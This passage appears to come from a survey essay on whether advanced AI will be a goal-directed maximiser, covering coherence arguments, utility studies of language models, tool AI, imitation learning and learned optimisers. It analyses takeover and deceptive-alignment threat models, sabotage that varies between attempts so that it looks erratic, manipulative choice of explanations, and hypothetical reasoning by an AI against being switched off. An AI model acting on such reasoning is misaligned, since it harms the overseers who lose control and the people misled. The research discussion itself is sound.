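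Company boards are one of Bales's reasons. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have consistent preferences, but the board, voting by majority, prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Firms face fierce competition and still let boards vote this way, presumably because the cycles do them little harm or because voting has other advantages. He also cites evidence that many animals satisfy the axioms better than people do. Richer preferences may be harder to keep consistent.

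Immunity to money pumps has limited value. A money pump hurts an agent only if the agent meets someone who knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. People who take advantage of others mostly use lies, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against these. Becoming immune also takes effort that an agent could spend on, say, understanding financial markets better, and exact expected-utility reasoning over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable.

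An AI might not even want a successor without its own flaws. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will give up resources to swap C for A. The first AI prefers C to A, so by its own preferences the successor is giving up resources for something worse.

Bales still thinks AI systems will probably come closer to expected-utility maximisation than they otherwise would, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. The delivery van's learned policy would follow the same pattern.

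### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if capable systems did satisfy all four axioms, this might tell us nothing about what they would do. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pressed this objection in 2018, using the utility function that makes any system a maximiser by description. If $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $a$ is the next action, the function is

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

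If the system can cease to exist, the function must also give 0 for every step after the first departure. Otherwise, the system might gain by departing once to last longer. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximises its own function of this kind, but it won't gather resources or resist being switched off.

The same move applies to the money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to turn an apple into a banana, another to turn the banana into a carrot and a third to get an apple back. We can model this agent as valuing an apple at the end more than a carrot in the middle, in which case it has made no mistake. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a more familiar case. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back where they started with less money, but they wanted to see Paris and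 did. A cycle of trades is a loss only for an agent that cares only about what it ends up with, and the theorem doesn't establish that any agent is like that.

Richard Ngo, who led *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, accepts Shah's point and says that every system behaves as a maximiser, but only some are goal-directed in the sense that worries people. Bales similarly concludes that we can predict something from the claim that an AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser only if we have independent reason to think its utility function is of a particular sort.

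Defenders reply that the worry was about preferences over outcomes, not exotic preferences over histories. If training rewards results, a system that keeps undoing its own progress scores badly, so a trained system will tend to look as if it ranks outcomes.

That argument is plausible, but it is about training, not rationality. Its strength depends on what developers reward and what networks learn from the reward, and theorems about preferences cannot settle either question.

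### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that coherence does not rule out any behaviour. She argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely, because whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it.

She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and later accepts a discount of $1 a week for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for what used to cost $5, since the morning classes are useless. An observer could suppose that the program prefers this exact sequence of deals. But suppose the program has separate preferences for having a membership, for having a better one and for saving money, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this,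 it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a rival program without the flaw has an advantage.

Grace thinks that repairing inconsistent preferences usually makes a system more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on about twelve than to come to prefer an intricate sequence of trades. It then stops undoing its own work. She compares an inconsistent agent to a car in which two people with different destinations keep taking turns driving.

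Grace notes that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that hundreds of thousands of years have not made people coherent. She adds that the pressure may not apply directly to a system with nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, though its makers' preferences could have a similar effect. Like Omohundro's argument, hers starts from a system that already has goals of some kind.

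Ngo objected that the argument relies on "preferences" inside the agent without adequately explaining what they are. He compared utility to health points in a video game. Game designers can prove things about health points, and real people do die when they take too much damage, but a surgeon who tried to build a liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about livers. Answering Ngo's objection would require looking inside actual systems.

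### Maximisers that do little harm

Calling a system a maximiser is also not enough to establish the fourth premise. Utility functions can cover an agent's actions as well as the state of the world. Suppose a trading program makes whatever trade a profit-maximising program would make if that trade is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. Under a utility function that gives 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it, the program is a perfect maximiser with a built-in side constraint. Other utility functions have a narrow scope. A chess engine searches very hard for winning moves, but it considers only legal moves on the board, so it never looks for ways to acquire more computers.

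A system's utility might instead be the number of chess games it wins, anywhere and at any time, with no upper limit. Bales calls such goals broadly scoped and suggests that they are the ones likely to produce the drives towards survival and resources that Bostrom described. The danger therefore comes from the kind of goal an AI has, and the coherence argument does not show which kind that will be.

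In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't form one overall utility function.

There are two reasons against relying on harmless maximisers. First, results are easier to score than conduct. A trading firm sees its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide that a trade was illegal. Developers who train on results may therefore get a system that pursues results. Second, a harmless maximiser is no help if a less scrupulous developer deploys a harmful one. These are serious worries, but they concern incentives and training methods and don't depend on theorems about preferences.

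### Fitting utility functions to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones to choose between pairs of these outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

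They fitted a statistical model to these choices in which the utility of an outcome $x$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The probability that the language model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives $\Phi(1)$, so the model should pick $x$ about 84% of the time. The test is whether the fitted utilities predict choices that played no part in the fitting.

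For OpenAI's GPT-4o, they predicted 92.0% of such choices, compared with 50.3% when the same procedure was applied to random answers. Accuracy was higher in more capable models, with a correlation of about 0.76 between accuracy and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a money-pump cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

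Mazeika and colleagues also tested the expected-utility property. They asked the models to compare gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, with other outcomes. They then compared the utility fitted to each gamble with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. The gap shrank as models became more capable. This was also true of gambles whose probabilities the models had to estimate, such as those that depended on a coming election.

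Shah's objection does not apply to these results, because the utilities are about outcomes and the researchers fixed them before making predictions that could have failed. The work also partly answers Ngo. Utilities that simple probes read from the internal activations of a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, predicted its choices almost as accurately as the directly fitted utilities did. In a small model, the probes did little better than chance. But a network can store a ranking of outcomes without using it to plan, so researchers need different tests to find out whether networks plan internally.

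The strongest doubts are about the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the high-level results of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. The paper also tested five leading models by changing only the format of survey questions, for instance by reversing the order of the answers. This often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human answers to the same survey. *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise warns that forced choices between two options create artifacts and generalise poorly.

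An agent that is indifferent between all options is still coherent, because it satisfies all four axioms. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that models have strong values of their own, such as valuing lives in one country above lives in another, more than it weakens the claim that their answers form a consistent order.

Language models did worse on a different consistency test. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, a $10 payment should make them indifferent to exchanging the two. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models questions of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. The models were estimating a person's preferences, not reporting their own, so this doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. It does suggest that ranking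 options correctly is much easier than judging how much more one is worth than another, and expected-utility calculations require those amounts.

### Preferences that do not motivate

People usually work harder for outcomes they really want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this holds for language models. They first repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average.

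They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese as entries in a competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. A panel of three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the promise.

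| What differed between the two prompts | How often the panel preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to work hard against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure, which comes from 8,400 pairs, is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse on these tasks and that the panel could tell. A planner that scored outcomes with the fitted utilities would have tried harder for the prizes it ranked highly, at least if it believed the sponsor's offer and could improve its work by trying. These models stated consistent preferences, but the preferences had no detectable effect on the quality of their writing.

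Mazeika and colleagues found some contrary evidence. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. But the models were still answering questions about preferences, and the essay competition is a closer test of whether preferences guide other work.

### Errors without a consistent direction

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how much the answers vary from one attempt to the next. They wanted to know whether capable AI will fail by pursuing the wrong goal consistently or by acting erratically, and they split the error on a task into two parts:

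$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their measure of *incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 0 and the error is the squared distance from it:

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
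|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two systems are equally inaccurate, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs checked by unit tests, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about equally accurate.

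Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers cut the variance in proportion to the number averaged, but an agent acting in the world often can't make several attempts and average them.

Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves downhill on a mathematical surface towards its lowest point. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which the team takes to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. On their account, a language model doesn't start out as an optimiser, and turning it into one takes considerable effort.

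This is compatible with the work of Mazeika and colleagues. A model can rank outcomes in a stable order on average and still act inconsistently over a fifty-step task. The coherence argument needs both stable preferences and reliable action, because a system that can't reliably act on its preferences is a poor maximiser.

Critics objected to the word "incoherence". The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), argued that the technical definition is uninteresting and that the presentation switches between that definition and the ordinary meaning. The abstract in the conference listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the later text of the paper uses the clearer term "error-incoherence".

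The objection is strong. A model could sabotage a program in a different place on every attempt, so that each time it fails a different one of 20 tests. On average it would pass each test 95% of the time, and 95% of its error would count as variance. The measure would put it near the erratic end of the scale, although its aim never changed. A model that guesses because it doesn't know the answer would get the same result.

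Another critic asked about a highly capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error would be variance, but it would make so few errors that it could pursue a bad goal very effectively. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's senior researchers, replied that this would be much better than having the two values swapped. Sohl-Dickstein also expects measured trends in bias and variance to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

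These trends are useful, but they come from 2025 models on tasks where the training target matched the intended target, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. They divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what people intended. They worry that the second part would come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one.

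## The sceptics' argument, from tool AI to language models

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to the early risk arguments because he thought an AI could be extremely capable without having goals. This objection was simpler than those based on preference axioms. He developed it in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who took the risk seriously and vouched for the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). Sceptics who point to language models have kept part of Karnofsky's objection but dropped the assumption, which he shared with his opponents, that the machine would contain a planner.

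### An AI that works like Google Maps

Karnofsky's model was route-finding software. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to trick the driver into accepting its suggestion. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the record of a phone call and the emails that followed, Karnofsky sketched a program for a general AI that works the same way. In simplified form, it runs:

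```
goal = interpret(user's request)
for each action on a fixed list:
    outcome = predict(action, fixed data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    remember this action if its score is the best yet
report(best action)
```

Only `predict` has to exceed the abilities of people and existing computers. Karnofsky pictured it as the human method of prediction running on better hardware with more data. The last line shows the user the plan and its expected consequences, and the user decides what to do.

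Karnofsky returned to the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, and a reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He called such a system a *tool*. An *agent* could run the same program except for the last line, which would become `execute(best action)`. If programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. He thought nearly all existing software allowed this, and that people should therefore expect advanced AI to work as a tool unless someone showed otherwise.

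Karnofsky also complained that risk writers had assumed they were dealing with agents. Omohundro, for example, had made goals part of the definition of an AI. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, told Karnofsky that some of his complaints were correct and others mistaken, and listed his complaint about tools among those the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

Tallinn's main reply was that a tool is one short program away from being an agent. Someone only has to write a "master" program that keeps asking the oracle what to do next and does it:

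```
repeat:
    packets = oracle("what should I send to the internet next to achieve G?")
    send(packets)
```

In Tallinn's example, the goal G is to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The oracle still only answers questions, but the oracle and the master program together pursue a goal. Karnofsky agreed that the master program would probably be easy to write, but he doubted that anyone sensible would run it. He compared running it to letting Google Maps drive the car, which he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do.

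Tallinn also worried about `predict`. He asked what would stop the oracle from using dangerous amounts of resources to answer a very hard question, such as a famous open problem in mathematics. Karnofsky saw no such danger in a function that takes in data and returns a forecast, since people also think about actions without performing them. By the end of their exchange, Tallinn put the chance below 10%, and probably below 1%, that the first general AI would be an oracle that had no side effects and was never used to build another kind of AI. Karnofsky thought this was the most likely form for a general AI to take if one appeared suddenly.

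Karnofsky called tool AI enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about a runaway machine.

Experience since then has supported Tallinn's view of the master program. The loop that turns a language model into an agent is such a program. Karnofsky expected people to connect an AI to the world only once they were very confident that it was safe, but developers now write these loops routinely and train models to work inside them.

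### Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Yudkowsky argued in reply to Karnofsky that most of the difficulty lay in the lines above `report`, because a planning oracle still contains a planner. The program has to work out what the user wants, predict what will happen in a world full of people, and search for good plans. It couldn't check every action, just as Google Maps doesn't check every route, so the plan it found would depend on its shortcuts as well as on the goal. He thought that making these parts safe would take nearly the same skills whether the program carried out the plan or only displayed it.

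He also thought that `report` hid a problem of its own. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read. Suppose the designers therefore make the system choose its explanation by the effect the explanation will have. It then picks the message

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \sum_o P(o \mid \text{the user reads } m)\, U(o)$$

which is the expected-utility formula with messages in place of actions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply offered an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is certain and close, having predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide. The disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

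Yudkowsky's example works only if the system searches over messages, whereas Karnofsky's program searched over plans and then displayed the best one. The reply therefore doesn't refute the design, but it does show that the design's safety depends on people being able to check the plans without the system's persuasive help, which gets harder as the plans get better.

Yudkowsky also doubted that software usually works as a tool. People mostly notice the programs that interact with them, but a computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a trading program places orders in microseconds without human approval.

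In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains why he gave up much of his position. He had guessed that AI experts ignored the risk because they had good counterarguments, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. But when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he saw no AI researcher use that argument against it. He gave a technical reason in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning makes it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers, whereas his sketch had assumed separate lines of code that a programmer could inspect. He still thought tools had potential, but he saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

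### The argument restated for language models

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about where a planner's output should go, but both accepted the loop that scores each action. A language model's program has no such loop, which allows a stronger objection:

1. The classic risk arguments describe explicit planners.
2. Language models are not explicit planners.
3. The dangers those arguments predict come from planning.
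4. Powerful future systems will resemble language models.

If all four premises are true, the classic arguments give little reason to expect those dangers from powerful future systems. But the systems might still be dangerous for other reasons.

The claim that the classic arguments describe explicit planners has good support, since AIXI is one and so is the paperclip maximiser as usually described. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, adds that the founding writers wrote when the best machine learning did things like rank search results. It also attributes to them a stronger reading of the orthogonality thesis than Bostrom's own, on which an AI's ultimate goal is like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for people. Language models are trained on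 human text, so any goals they have are not drawn at random in this way.

The premise is true of the equations and the famous examples, but Bostrom and Omohundro did not restrict their conclusions to machines with a planner in their program. A goal also doesn't have to be random to be dangerous, since people's goals aren't random and some people start wars.

### Simulators and stored answers

A second group of sceptical ideas concerns what a language model does if it doesn't plan. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a base model is best understood as a simulator. It has learned to predict how texts continue, much as a physics engine computes how objects move, and it simulates the characters in the text. A good model can write clever plans for both a general who wants to hold a bridge and a spy who wants to blow it up, without having either goal itself.

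*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) makes a related but more cautious claim. To predict the next word, a model sometimes has to infer what the writer believes, wants and intends, and the paper argues that current models do form partial representations of these states, both for the writer and for people mentioned in the text. They typically err by producing text that may be grammatical but that no author with coherent beliefs and goals would write. If this is right, there is no single answer to what a base model wants, because the author it is modelling changes with the prompt.

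This makes a language model quite unlike AIXI, but a simulated planner still produces plans. If someone connects the model to tools and the model writes the spy's part, the spy's commands run on a real computer and can do the same damage whether the wish to blow up the bridge belongs to the model or to a character. Under the simulator view, the important questions become which characters a model plays, how well they plan, and whether fine-tuning, which trains the model to play one helpful assistant in every conversation, makes the assistant's goals as stable as a single agent's.

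In the same year, the AI researcher Beren Millidge drew a different contrast, between search at run time, which he called direct optimisation, and answers stored by training, which he called amortised optimisation. Recalling 7 × 8 from memorised times tables is like amortised optimisation, while working out 47 × 86 by long multiplication is like direct optimisation, which is slower but can handle problems with no stored answer. AIXI relies entirely on search, as does PlaNet when it chooses actions. A basic language model is much closer to the memorised tables, since it uses about the same computation for the next token whether the question is easy or hard. *Reward is not the optimization target*, another essay from 2022, makes the compatible point that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour without necessarily making the system want reward.

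Stored answers should be less alarming than search for two reasons. Their quality is limited by the training that produced them, so a system that relies on them is less likely to invent a strategy unlike anything it has seen. Extra computing power at run time also barely improves them, whereas a planner can use it to look further ahead.

The trouble is that developers can combine the two very easily. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 30% of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that a verifier recognises a correct answer. If a developer samples 16 answers and the verifier picks out a correct one, the system succeeds whenever at least one attempt does:

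$$1 - 0.7^{16} \approx 0.997$$

A few lines of code have added a search that uses the stored answers as candidates, without changing the weights. Written reasoning does something similar within a single answer, because the model can try an approach, see that it fails and try another. Language models therefore start out relying on stored answers, but the systems built from them can also search.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, object to the premise more directly. They describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive base policy. With $\pi$ as the trained policy, $\pi_0$ as the base policy and $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, training of this kind raises

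$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The sum is called the KL divergence, and it is large when the trained policy often does things that the base policy considered improbable. Suppose there are two possible actions, and reward training raises the probability of one of them to 0.9:

| Base policy's probability for that action | Size of the sum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
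| 0.05 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 5.9 |

The rarer a behaviour is among people, the more strongly the penalty discourages it. If the penalty worked perfectly, a language model would remain close to an imitation of people even after reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and their co-authors argue that it can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour. Such a predictor keeps many hypotheses open, so it can't rule much out in an unfamiliar situation. It may give a strange action a probability of 0.05 where 0.001 would have been safer, which makes the penalty for that action smaller.

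### Imitation and the dangers of planning

The premise that the predicted dangers come from planning is easy to defend for shutdown, because the classic argument gives no reason to expect a system to resist being switched off if it doesn't predict that this will happen.

The AI Frontiers essay goes further and argues that imitation produces roughly human goals as well as human skills. It says that gains in reasoning have come largely from imitating people, and that it is hard to imagine Claude or GPT-5 recounting a pile of paperclips until the world is used up. Difficulty imagining an outcome is weak evidence against it, but the underlying point has some merit, because a system that learned from people when a job counts as finished has a reason to stop that an exact maximiser lacks.

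The essay also questions whether planning is as dangerous as Bostrom and Omohundro thought. It cites Gallow, who found some truth in instrumental convergence but thought claims that catastrophe is the default outcome were greatly overstated. It also repeats Salib's 2024 argument that a rational AI might refuse to build a more powerful successor because it could not guarantee that the successor would share its goals. This gives an AI a reason for caution, but people who build AI today also lack that guarantee, and most of them have gone ahead.

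The most careful defence of imitation learning comes from two of the researchers who had warned that a planning agent would take control of its reward. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025) starts by arguing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it. An AI that took total control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and an advanced imitation learner, by definition, imitates people well.

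One objection is that nobody has ever had the power to rule everyone, so history can't show what people would do with it, and several rulers have taken as much power as they could get. This weakens the argument's claim about control more than its claim about extinction. But permanent rule by a human-like AI would still be a catastrophe by most standards, even if the AI kept people alive.

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that imitation learners could nonetheless cause extinction. Two come from Yudkowsky, and one each from Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct, and Branwen thinks his scenario is just plausible enough to discuss.

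| Argument | How imitation is supposed to go wrong | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | Good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part that chooses wants accurate predictions and takes over the world to get them. | That part has only ever affected the computation around it, so the simplest theory of its own effects stops there. |
| Cartesian demon | The predictor suspects that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and copies harmful "mistakes" they slip in. | A theory with the same data and no such beings is simpler. |
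| Simplicity of optimality | "Do X optimally" is simpler than "do X as a person would", so the system learns to do X optimally. | The system must fit all its data, and no person has ever pursued X by taking over the world. |
| Character destiny | The system decides that its text is the story of an AI that takes over, and continues the story. | A human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitated author doesn't either. |
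| Rational subroutine | Imitating people who plan requires a part that can plan, and that part seizes power. | People plan in an ordinary, slightly lazy way, and nothing carries out the plans the part produces. |
| Deceptive alignment | A part with a goal of its own imitates well during training so that it can act later. | Training would wear that part away, because a constant "yes" could do its job. |

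The rational-subroutine argument revives the dispute over tool AI. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should approximate the process behind them, and that this process involves planning. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of actions and a model of their effects as inputs, and only returns a plan. A network predicting someone's next email might work out how that person would buy computers, but computing that plan does not carry it out.

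Karnofsky had said much the same about `report`. The reply is sound for plans that stay inside the network, but if the network runs as an agent, it sends the email it predicts. The agent then carries out plans about as good as those of the people it imitates, possibly in thousands of copies at once, a situation no person has been in.

On deceptive alignment, Cohen and Hutter point out that the original paper drew its examples from reinforcement learning, so agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a claim about imitators. They argue that during training, an agent hidden in an imitator could only approve the output of the part that does the imitating. Each training update changes the weights anyway, and the agent can't use a yes-or-no choice to steer thousands of numbers. Its abilities should therefore decay, like a network's skill at recognising musicians after its training switches entirely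 to pictures. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends partly on the network's design.

Cohen and Hutter restrict their conclusion to systems trained to be human-like. They still regard reinforcement-learning agents and similar long-term planners as an extinction risk, and they advise regulators to restrict those systems without burdening imitators. Their argument fits current products poorly, because in the same year they classed every leading language model as a reinforcement-learning agent. It applies well to a base model, but how well it applies to a chat model or a coding agent depends on how far later training has pulled the model away from imitation. The AI Frontiers essay similarly warns that training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers may undo some of the human-like character that came from imitation. It compares these models to the board-game program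 AlphaZero, whose strategies people sometimes can't follow.

Some dangers also don't need planning. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) disputes the idea that a system can do little harm if it only produces text. It describes how a badly specified objective could lead such a system to produce harmful content, exploit flaws in the objective, or deceive and manipulate people. A model could learn manipulative phrases because they earned high ratings, without having to predict anything. The PPO agents that relieved simulated needs found an easy source of reward in the same way. The premise that danger comes from planning is most plausible for the gravest prediction, that a system will resist human control in situations its training never covered.

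The AI Frontiers essay argues that we should worry more that AI systems might be too much like people. People are fairly well aligned with one another and still fight over scarce resources, so human-like AI systems might also fight people over them. The essay proposes legal institutions as a remedy, starting with rights for sufficiently capable AI systems to own property, make contracts and sue.

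### Agents that write down their goals

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini challenge both sides, because they accept that language-model agents plan but still think them safer. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) considers programs that repeatedly call a language model and keep their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Such an agent functions as though it had beliefs and desires. It makes plans to satisfy its desires and updates those plans as its beliefs change, so people can predict its behaviour much as they predict one another's.

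Suppose an agent's file contains the sentence "Goal: book the cheapest train to Leeds before Friday." The agent searches for trains, records the prices, writes a plan, and revises the plan when a train sells out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design eases three problems:

- *Reward misspecification*, where designers fail to capture what they want in a numerical reward. Here they can write what they want in a sentence.
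- *Goal misgeneralisation*, where a system learns from training to pursue an unintended goal that only shows up in new situations. Here the goal comes from the file.
- *Uninterpretability*, where nobody can tell what a network is trying to do. Here anyone can read the plan.

They conclude that such agents significantly reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, and have estimated that they reduce it by about a factor of ten.

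Instrumental convergence still applies to these agents. An agent whose file tells it to make as many paperclips as possible could reason in plain English that being switched off would mean fewer paperclips. Such agents are safer because their written goals are more likely to be acceptable and because people have a chance to read a dangerous plan before the agent acts on it. Language models also come close to supplying what the `interpret` line in Karnofsky's sketch needed, a program that understands requests as well as a person does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that agents built on these models could attach probabilities to their beliefs and utilities to outcomes, which would bring them close to explicit planners with readable parts.

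The argument's weak point is the link between the sentences in the file and the agent's behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models' written explanations don't always give the real reasons for their answers. The network that reads the file may also have learned tendencies in training that appear nowhere in the file. If so, goal misgeneralisation could recur in the model that interprets the goal. A commenter also asked Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini whether their approach would be too slow to compete, and why they had not discussed attacks on the underlying model.

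One of their proposed safeguards has a similar weakness. Developers could run ten copies of the model and act on a plan only if all ten recommend it. If each copy independently recommended a harmful plan 10% of the time, all ten would do so about once in ten billion cases. But copies of one model share weights and therefore flaws, so in the worst case all ten would recommend the harmful plan together 10% of the time. Using ten different models would help more.

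Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also set aside catastrophes caused by malicious people. Inchul Yum objected that agents that reliably do what their users ask are also easier to misuse, so solving alignment might make the world less safe overall. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that the added risk of misuse has to be weighed against the reduced risk of losing control, which Yum's list of bad outcomes leaves out. He adds that surveillance systems will improve whether or not anyone solves alignment. But he agrees that malicious use is a serious danger and that reducing one risk may increase the other. Karnofsky also worried in 2011 that his tool could be misused.

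### Whether future systems will resemble language models

The premise that future systems will resemble today's language models is supported by the fact that the most capable general systems today are built on them. But "resemble" is vague. A future system could keep the network and the training on human text, and add far more reinforcement learning, a large search at run time and a loop that runs for weeks. Its developers would still see it as a language model, but it would be much less accurate to say that it imitates people and answers from what it has stored. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the researcher Steven Byrnes and the founders of the company Mechanize still disagree about the forecast.

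In 2011, Tallinn gave Karnofsky one reason to expect such additions. He wrote that if several groups had oracles, each would feel pressure to improve its predictions and to cut the time its oracle spent waiting for a person.

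## Planners produced by training

Language models learn grammar and chemistry in training, though nobody programs either into them. Training might produce a planner in the same way, so sceptics who point to language models can't rule one out just because nobody writes a planning step into them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* whether this could happen, and what goal such a planner would have.

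### An optimiser defined by its structure

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function". That function must also be "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour alone does not make a system an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, although its designer searched among possible tools. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic".

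Because it depends on structure, the definition avoids Shah's objection that every system maximises something. PlaNet is an optimiser in this sense. So is gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks by repeatedly nudging the weights in whichever direction improves the score. If gradient descent happens to build a network that runs its own search, there are two optimisers, and they can have different objectives. The *base objective* is what training scores. The *mesa-objective* is what the network's own search scores, and such a network is a mesa-optimiser. If the network searches perfectly, the two fit together like this:

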